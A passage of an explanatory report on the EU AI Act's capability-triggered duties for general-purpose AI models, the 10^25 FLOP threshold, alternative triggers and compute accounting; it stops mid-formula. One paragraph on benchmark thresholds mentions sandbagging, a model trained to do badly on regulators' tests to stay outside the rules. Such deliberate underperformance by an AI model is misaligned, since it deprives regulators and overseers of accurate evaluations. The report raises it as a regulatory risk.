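# Reporting, testing and audit duties triggered by the compute or capability of frontier AI models in EU law

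## Two ways the EU AI Act attaches duties to AI

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts start to apply on different dates between 2025 and 2028. Most of the Act regulates AI according to its use. For example, it attaches heavy duties to software that ranks job applicants and almost none to software that sorts holiday photographs, even if the two share most of their code.

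Chapter V of the Act covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Its strictest duties depend on how capable a model is, regardless of how it is later used. These capability-triggered duties apply to a company when its model's training compute or measured capability passes a threshold. The compute threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic that computers carry out during training. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also apply the duties to a model below the threshold by formally designating it. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises the companies concerned, and the Commission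 has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

### Models, systems and providers

The Act separates AI systems from AI models. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article does not define an AI model as such. In ordinary technical usage, a model is the component that training produces, in practice a large file of numbers, and it becomes part of a system when someone adds the software through which people use it. If a bank builds a loan-advice page on a language model licensed from another company, the bank has made a system and the other company has supplied the model.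 The Act's term for the bank is "downstream provider".

Article 3 defines a GPAI model as one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different downstream systems. This definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. For example, a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both conditions, but the Commission says it is not a GPAI model if transcribing speech is all it can do well.

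The provider is the person or body that develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not customers pay. A provider that offers a model in the EU has the same duties whether it is based in France, the United States, China or anywhere else.

"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available on the EU market for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission's examples for GPAI models, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include offering the model through an API (an interface that lets other software call it), uploading it to a public repository, running it as a cloud service and building it into a chatbot or phone app. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that uses its model only internally has also placed it on the market if it does so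 for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. In practice, this exemption is limited for the largest models, because a provider must notify the Commission once it knows a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which can happen during training.

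### Categories that depend on use

The use-based part of the Act sorts systems by "intended purpose", which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk.

The top tier covers the practices that Article 5 prohibits, of which the Commission counts nine. For example, nobody may sell or use a system that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

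High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements that include a risk management system, controls on training data, technical documentation and testing against metrics that suit the intended purpose. A system can be high-risk for two reasons. It may be a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety check under the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, as with some AI in surgical robots. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, as with software that sorts CVs for recruiters. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm and, for example, only performs a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people cannot be exempt. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

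The level below these covers systems with transparency duties under Article 50. For example, the provider of an image generator must mark its output as artificially generated. All other systems, such as spam filters, are in the lowest level, where the Act adds almost nothing beyond a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI.

A ban that EU legislators added in 2026 blurs the line between use and capability. It covers systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to systems intended to make such material, and also to any system whose design, training or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The ban is still limited to systems and a particular kind of output, so it differs from a duty that applies to a model wherever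 it is used.

### How model duties entered the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the Act contained only the use-based scheme. That scheme works well when a maker can state what its system is for, as with a CV sorter, but the maker of a large language model can't name a comparably specific purpose. In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a position with some rules for "general purpose AI systems". In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for what it called foundation models. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and argued for codes of conduct instead. The December 2023 compromise established the present design, with light duties for all GPAI models and heavier ones for the most capable.

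### The two levels of model duties

The lower level is in Article 53. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, every provider of a GPAI model must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
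- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Any provider is exempt from the first two duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use.

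The exemption does not apply to a GPAI model with systemic risk, the Act's name for a model with high-impact capabilities or an equivalent impact. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with equivalent impact. The legal definition in Article 3 adds that the harm must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning through the many products that other companies build on the model.

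Providers of these models owe everything in Article 53 and four further duties under Article 55, whose text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of an online edition of the Act by a non-profit organisation:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully.
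- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- **Incident reporting.** It must track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on to an adequate standard.

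The duty to notify the Commission about such a model is not among these four because it comes from Article 52. However, the European Commission's short overview, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists notification first and does not list evaluation separately. The articles are therefore a better basis for a compliance plan.

Model duties and use-based duties can apply together. A company that trains a model above the 10^25 FLOP line and sells its own CV-sorting product must meet Articles 53 and 55 for the model and, once they apply, the high-risk requirements for the product. If a second company builds the CV sorter, the high-risk requirements fall on that company, which depends on the information the model's provider must supply under Article 53.

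### Kinds of legal instrument

Several kinds of document fill in these duties, and they differ in who writes them and how far they bind.

The AI Act is a **regulation**, which means it applies without national laws to implement it. Article 113 ends by making the Act "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive would have needed a national law in each of the 27 member states.

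A **delegated act** lets the Commission change or supplement non-essential parts of a regulation, if the regulation gives it that power. The Commission can use one to amend the compute threshold or to update the annexes that list what model documentation must contain. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a delegated act currently takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three months.

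An **implementing act** sets uniform rules for carrying out an existing law. The Commission drafts it, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it. For example, if the Commission finds a code of practice on marking AI-generated content inadequate, it may set common rules in an implementing act. The Commission could also use an implementing act to approve a code of practice for GPAI models until legislators removed that option in July 2026. It now only publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

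**Guidelines** set out how the European Commission reads the law. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on its guidelines, so a provider that departs from them should expect to defend its reading.

A **code of practice** sets out specific measures that a provider can adopt to show that it complies. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, and the Commission and the member states have accepted it as adequate. Signing is voluntary and doesn't change a provider's underlying duties, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

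A **harmonised standard** is a technical standard that a European standardisation organisation adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities treat it as meeting the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Codes of practice give no such presumption, according to recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published.

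### When the duties apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the Act's dates. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* lists most of the current dates, and the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the deadline for older models.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. |
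| 2 February 2025 | The definitions and the first eight prohibitions apply. |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for GPAI models apply to models that reach the market from this date. |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 enters into force. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over GPAI model providers, including fines. The transparency duties in Article 50 apply to new systems. |
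| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material applies. Generators already on the market before August 2026 must mark their output. |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers of GPAI models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 must comply. |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems, such as CV sorters (originally 2 August 2026). |
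| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules apply to AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027). |

The legislators postponed the high-risk rules because standards and guidance were late and many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. They did not change the dates for model duties, so the newer part of the Act began to apply first. In December 2026 the provider of a frontier model can already be fined under Chapter V, while the provider of a CV-sorting system has another year before the high-risk requirements apply.

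The two sets of rules also treat products already on sale differently. A high-risk system placed on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers of older GPAI models must comply by 2 August 2027, whether or not they change the model.

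## Choosing the trigger and keeping it up to date

The heavier duties in Chapter V take a lot of work for providers and staff time for the Commission, so EU legislators needed a way to pick out the models that warrant them. They chose training compute, though they could have chosen other measures, and the Commission has the power to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

The best choice depends on what the trigger is for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is one of six studies by outside experts that the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published to inform the Act's rules on GPAI models. It describes two possible aims. A regulator may want to look closely at the newest models and learn what is coming, or it may want to cover every model that reaches a particular level of capability. For the first aim, a compute threshold has to rise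 over time, because developers keep using more compute. For the second, it has to fall, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first aim, since it compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day.

### What a good trigger needs

Under either aim, a good trigger has five properties:

- It tracks risk, so that models above the line are more likely to cause large-scale harm than models below it.
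- The provider can work it out before release, while there is still time to prevent harm.
- An authority can check it cheaply. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
- A provider can't easily stay below the line while building an equally capable model.
- The regulator can update it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the metric itself if necessary, as well as changing the number.

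No available measure has all five.

### Why compute predicts capability

A large language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make those predictions more accurate. More compute lets a developer use more parameters, more text or both. Researchers have found that prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models, where larger training runs had clearly lower error.

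Lower prediction error tends to bring broader abilities. Average scores over many tests rise with compute, although Erben and colleagues call this correlation weak and find that compute doesn't reliably predict performance on a single task. A regulator who knows only that a model was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP can expect it to be broadly competent, but can't tell whether it is good at finding security holes in software. The link from capability to systemic risk is weaker still, and Erben and colleagues describe it as poorly understood.

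Compute does better on the practical criteria. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three advantages of compute over data, algorithms and finished models as a target for regulation. Large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations. A company must also plan its chip use before training, so it can estimate the total compute in advance. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules normally gets a weaker model.

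Another advantage is that regulators could concentrate on the very few companies that could afford the largest training runs, and leave smaller developers and users alone (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

Compute is easier to verify in theory than it has been in practice. Cloud companies hold records that could confirm a provider's figures, but Ansari notes that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on what developers report. None of them has set up an independent technical check.

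### What weakens the link

**Algorithmic efficiency** is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given number of operations. Better data, model designs and training methods all improve it. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, outscored the original GPT-4 from March 2023 on most common benchmarks. Its developer's published figures imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, a third of the EU threshold, while outside estimates put GPT-4 above the threshold.

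Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, so the smaller model gains abilities that the larger one needed far more compute to acquire. Training on text written by other models, known as synthetic data, can have a similar effect. Erben and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of them. With good synthetic data, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% more compute. A 125-million-parameter model reached 63%. These small models still seem to lack large models' flexibility across subjects, so the results are better evidence about narrow skills than about general capability.

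Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, such as correct solutions to maths problems. It usually comes after pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns from text. Its compute counts towards the total, but it can improve reasoning much more per operation than pre-training does. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used only about 1% as much compute for supervised fine-tuning, an older method of post-training, as for pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, post-training took about 20% of the training compute and produced disproportionately large gains. This is only one case, but if developers kept reusing one base model and improved it this way with little extra compute, capability could rise a lot while total compute barely changed. Erben and colleagues conclude that this would make compute thresholds ineffective,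 but they saw no sign of it happening in 2025.

**Inference compute** is the compute a model uses when it runs. A model can use more of it by reasoning longer before it answers, or by making many attempts and keeping the best, without adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly and reasons for longer. A gap of that size would put the first model well above the EU threshold and the second well below it. Software that gives a model tools and lasting memory can also add capability without any training.

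Erben and colleagues leave inference compute out of their threshold because they expect downstream companies to apply the techniques that use it. That makes sense when a customer chooses to run a model a hundred times, but it is less convincing when the provider itself sells a model designed to reason for several minutes before each answer. Their method does count inference during training, for example when a model generates its own practice material.

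A compute threshold can also distort technical choices. The think tank CERRE (2025) objects that one-dimensional thresholds depart from the technologically neutral approach of the rest of the Act. For example, some developers train several models separately and merge them. Under the Act, the compute used to train all of them could count towards the threshold, although the merged model isn't proportionally more capable. A developer near the threshold then has a reason to avoid merging, even if it would produce a better model.

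### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these limits. They argue that a threshold only has to identify the models worth examining, and that the examination can then measure the risk. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reach a similar conclusion and call compute the most suitable metric currently available. Heim also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study with three others, so the two works are not fully independent.

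A tax office does something similar when it audits people with high incomes more often. It does so because income is easy to check and shows where the large sums are, not because it assumes these people cheat more.

Some mistakes by a filter are acceptable if a later step corrects them. When the EU threshold covers a harmless model, the provider bears the cost of compliance but can contest the classification. When it misses a dangerous one, the Commission can designate that model. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability. Erben and colleagues reply that the EU does not have to lower the threshold to cover an unusually capable small model, because the Commission can designate it individually.

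This works only if the Commission finds such models. Caputo expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumed" suggests, because it provides a definite cutoff, while the other routes require officials to know which models to look at. That was manageable when a handful of well-known companies led the field, but it becomes much harder if many developers can build highly capable models with modest amounts of compute.

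### Benchmark results

Capability tests avoid the need for a proxy. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, in another of the six studies, propose a procedure that the AI Office could use to decide whether a model has high-impact capabilities:

1. An expert group selects a varied set of benchmarks, covering for example general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and programming.
2. The regulator builds a table of scores for many models, both weak and strong.
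3. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the largest share of the differences between models. The authors treat this combination as a measure of general capability.
4. The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that matches or exceeds its combined score is above the line.

For a new model, the combined score is Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and spread of results on that benchmark across the table, and wᵢ is the benchmark's weight. Subtracting the average and dividing by the spread puts all benchmarks on the same scale. The worked example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, but the regulator would choose the reference model in practice. A model that does poorly on individual benchmarks needs no further testing, which saves effort.

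This method would identify a small model that performs like a large one. It would also be fairly cheap, since the proposal is to avoid benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 to run or take a skilled person more than three days. But nobody can run the tests until the model exists, so a regulator can't use a benchmark threshold to learn that a large training run is about to start.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that they can no longer separate the best models. The paper counts a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score. It suggests that HumanEval, one of the programming tests in its example, might already have reached that point by May 2025. It recommends updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the reference model every six months.

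Gaming is a more serious problem for capability thresholds than for compute thresholds. A provider could train a model to do badly on the chosen tests, which researchers call sandbagging. If the tests are public, providers can assess their own models, but they also know which tests a model would have to fail. Secret tests reduce this risk but leave providers less certain about their legal position.

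### Reach

Some harms grow with the number of people who use a model, even if the model is far from the frontier. Slightly biased advice about job applications from a popular assistant can affect millions of people. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act accounts for this by treating a significant effect on the internal market because of a model's reach as a separate ground for systemic risk.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model through an app or an API. It proposes a reporting threshold for providers and presents reach as a complement to compute and capability measures. The Digital Services Act already uses a trigger of this kind, placing its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

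In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. In their view, the AI Act's compute threshold may miss smaller systems deeply embedded in critical infrastructure while covering large models that society hardly depends on. They also see no reason why discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models.

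A count of users would not fully solve their problem, though. A model that helps run a power grid, or one that criminals use to plan cyberattacks, may have only a few dozen direct users. Reach is also hard to know before release, unless the provider is adding the model to a product that already has a large audience. And once a provider has published a model's weights, it cannot count the people who run copies on their own computers. Reach is therefore useful as an additional trigger for widely used models, but it would be a poor replacement for a trigger that works before release.

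### The developer's size or spending

A law could instead cover companies above a certain size. Revenue appears in audited accounts, changes slowly and is available before any particular model exists. A company-based trigger can also cover everything a developer does, including models it keeps for internal use, without anyone having to decide where one model ends and the next begins. It exempts small firms and universities by design.

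Revenue is a weak sign of what a company's models can do. A revenue threshold would miss a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales, but would cover a retailer with large sales and a modest language model. Total spending on AI research would track capability better, but regulators would have to define it, and companies could move some of it to affiliates or suppliers.

The cost of training a particular model comes closer to compute. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP corresponds to about $7 million. The price of an operation falls by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so $7 million would pay for roughly 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after three years. A fixed cost threshold would therefore rise slowly in compute terms without any action by the regulator. Erben and colleagues still prefer compute, because there is no standard way to decide whether a model's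 cost includes staff and failed experiments.

### Combining several measures

Legislators can require a model to pass two tests to be covered, such as high compute and a developer with high revenue. The law then covers fewer models and burdens fewer small firms, but it misses more of the harmful ones. If passing either test is enough, the law covers more models, including more harmless ones. Legislators can also apply the tests in sequence, using a simple measure to select models and a more demanding one to examine them.

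On paper, the AI Act already combines several measures. When the Commission considers designating a model, it must apply the criteria in *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute or cost of training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Under the annex, a model is also presumed to have a high impact on the internal market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. A provider can normally check that figure only after release and cannot calculate in advance how the Commission would weigh the other criteria, so compute is the only number it can use before release.

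Applying the measures in sequence meets the five criteria best. Compute gives early warning with little effort, and capability tests can then correct classification errors once the model exists. Reach could bring in models that become risky because so many people rely on them. But each added measure needs its own definition, data and updates, which is a lot of work for a small office.

### Thresholds outside the EU

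California, New York and South Korea have also written compute thresholds into law. The table shows the thresholds as enacted.

| Law | Model threshold | Company threshold | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | Has applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
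| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further criteria | None for the safety duties | In force since January 2026 |

The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of the others. The provider of a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP must meet all the systemic-risk duties in the EU, but the model falls below the model threshold in the other three jurisdictions. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 for its reporting duties, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

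The laws also differ in how they change. The Commission can itself change the EU threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year from 2027 and recommend updates, but only the state legislature can adopt them.

### How a fixed line drifts

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and to supplement benchmarks and indicators when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art (European Commission, *Article 51*). This wording creates a duty but leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. It sets no deadline or formula, and any new threshold would first have to pass the three-month objection period for delegated acts.

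Ansari cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that rate, if legislators set a threshold equal to the compute of the largest training run at the time, the largest run three years (six doublings) later would use about 64 times the threshold.

Legislators agreed on the EU threshold in December 2023, three years ago. If the largest training run had been right at the threshold then, and compute had doubled every six months since, the largest run would now use about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or 64 times the threshold. Erben and colleagues put growth between 2018 and 2024 at four- to five-fold a year. Four-fold growth is the same as doubling every six months, and five-fold growth would make the largest run 125 times the threshold.

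Efficiency gains, by contrast, are a reason to lower the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can train a model as capable as one that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Under these assumptions, a model at the threshold today is far behind the frontier but considerably stronger than the models the legislators had in mind. Someone who wants the rules to follow the frontier will conclude that the threshold is too low, while someone who thinks the capabilities of 2023 already carried systemic risk will find it too high.

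The examples in Article 51(3) could support either lowering or raising the threshold. "Algorithmic improvements" are a reason to lower a threshold that represents a fixed capability, while "increased hardware efficiency" is more naturally a reason to raise one. The reference to the state of the art and the definition of high-impact capabilities together favour a threshold that rises as frontier models advance.

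Erben and colleagues add two reasons to raise the threshold that have little to do with technology. First, society may become better at coping with a capability, for example because defenders gain the same tools as attackers, and then a model that once deserved scrutiny no longer does. Second, the regulator can examine only a limited number of models.

### How many models are above it

According to Heim and Koessler, Inflection-2, from the US company Inflection AI, was the one model available in the EU in July 2024 that was officially reported to have crossed 10^25 FLOP. Estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above the line, and they thought there might be a handful more.

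The count has since grown, but recent figures conflict. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training compute, had identified more than 30 such models worldwide by mid-2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* attributes a count of more than 30 to Epoch AI for May 2026. The same website's *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to Epoch AI a month earlier. The lower figure may come from a narrower definition, and both reports are second-hand. Because Epoch AI itself had counted more than 30 a year earlier, that figure is best treated as a minimum.

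Forecasts are no more precise. Erben and colleagues projected the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. Much of the uncertainty exists because few developers publish their training compute. A worldwide count also differs from the number of models the AI Office supervises, because the count may include models that nobody offers in the EU.

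Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even the minimum of 30 models exceeds that range and strains the system they have in mind, because the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, little more than one per model.

### The review of the 10^25 line

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of AI safety, also supports revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification. So both governments that want lighter regulation and people who worry most about the risks support changing the threshold, though they may not agree on what should replace it.

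In July 2025, the Commission planned to brief the member states that September. It preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, and the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk.

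Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, and that tens of models were likely to cross it within months. The official text as consolidated on 27 July 2026 keeps the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission describes it on its website as "currently under review".

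A provider should plan on the existing threshold until a delegated act changing it takes effect. Large training runs typically last two to six months, so a company that starts a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP now could finish before any new threshold applies. Postponing the required work in the hope of falling outside the rules would be risky.

### Options for a new line

The simplest change is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend 10^26 FLOP because they think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The change would take only one delegated act, providers could plan around it, and the EU would match the threshold used in California, New York and South Korea. But if frontier compute doubles every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and the new threshold would then be as far behind the frontier as the current one is today. A higher threshold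 would also exclude efficient models trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, some of which may be very capable.

A threshold tied to the frontier would rise automatically as training runs grow. For example, it could be set at one tenth of the largest known training run, so a largest run of 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP would give a threshold of 6.4 × 10^25. However, one company's decision would then change the duties of all the others. If a developer trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would jump to 10^27 and rivals below that would no longer be covered, although their models would be no safer than before. Developers would also have a reason to reveal or conceal large runs to move the threshold. Using the average trend among frontier models instead of the largest run would reduce both problems.

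Regular reviews are a middle course. The study's summary suggests two a year, while its detailed analysis leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Either way, it recommends that regulators publish expected future ranges so that companies can plan. With four-fold annual growth, the frontier doubles in six months, so a threshold reviewed twice a year needs to allow for that. Regular reviews look more workable than a strict formula because the Commission could ignore a single extreme training run and respond to a sudden gain in efficiency. They also fit the existing wording of Article 51(3) more safely than a threshold that changes automatically.

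A capability test is closest to the legal definition because both concern what models can do. It can't replace compute for early notice, but the Commission could use it to decide which models stay covered after training and which models below the compute threshold should be designated. Article 51(3) already allows the Commission to add the benchmarks and indicators such a test would require.

Raising the compute threshold is safer if the Commission first has a working capability test to catch strong models that fall below it. The priorities in the internal note reverse this order, with the threshold under review and the criteria for systemic risk postponed. If the Commission follows them, a model trained efficiently with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could lose its presumption of systemic risk before the AI Office has a settled way to decide whether to designate it.

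## Estimating training compute and deciding whether a model is covered

While the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, a provider has to work out which side of it a model falls on. The European Commission explained in its July 2025 guidelines how it expects providers to do this:

1. Decide whether the model is a GPAI model at all.
2. Before the large pre-training run starts, estimate all the compute that will count towards the model's total.
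3. Compare that estimate with 10^25 FLOP.
4. If the estimate is below the threshold, keep tracking actual and expected compute, even after release.

The AI Office sent GPAI providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler (2026) infers from the requests that the office expects providers to have already checked their models against the GPAI and systemic-risk criteria. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents such providers.

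### Is it a GPAI model?

A model meets the European Commission's rule of thumb if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate either language, including computer code and speech, or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output does.

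The threshold of 10^23 FLOP comes from recital 98 of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Training such a model typically takes about that much compute. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), an April draft, had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised it after removing several models from its reference examples because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The threshold is still low. One of the final examples exceeds it with only 1.7 billion parameters, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which took 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

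A song generator trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both conditions, because it exceeds the compute threshold and generates speech when it sings lyrics. It still isn't a GPAI model if making music is all it does well.

Models that only write code are harder to classify. The draft guidelines gave a code-only model as an example of one that might not be covered because its abilities were narrow. The final guidelines omit this example, so the provider of such a model shouldn't rely on the exception without good evidence that the model can do little else.

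For this first test, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, a narrower count than it uses for the 10^25 threshold. If a company uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP for training and another 5 × 10^22 to generate private training data, its model is still below the 10^23 threshold on the plain wording of the guidelines.

### Which compute counts towards 10^25

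For the systemic-risk threshold, the European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of compute to include and exclude, and warns that the list of exclusions may change.

| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
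| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including data the provider throws away | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model from which the provider distils the new one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
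| Evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | No |
| Research and failed experiments that help only through what staff learn from them | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

The rule on discarded data can add a lot to the compute total. If a company generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for generating all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The same reasoning applies to the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. Training the reward model doesn't count, but the guidelines don't address the compute spent running it to score those answers. The broad rule suggests that this counts.

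Later training by the same provider adds to the same total, even after release, because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one lifecycle. A model released at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold if its provider uses another 6 × 10^23 FLOP to improve it a year later. A provider could dispute counting compute used after release, because recital 111 of the Act refers to activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment".

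### Estimating from the model's architecture

In a dense language model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. For most large models of this type, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

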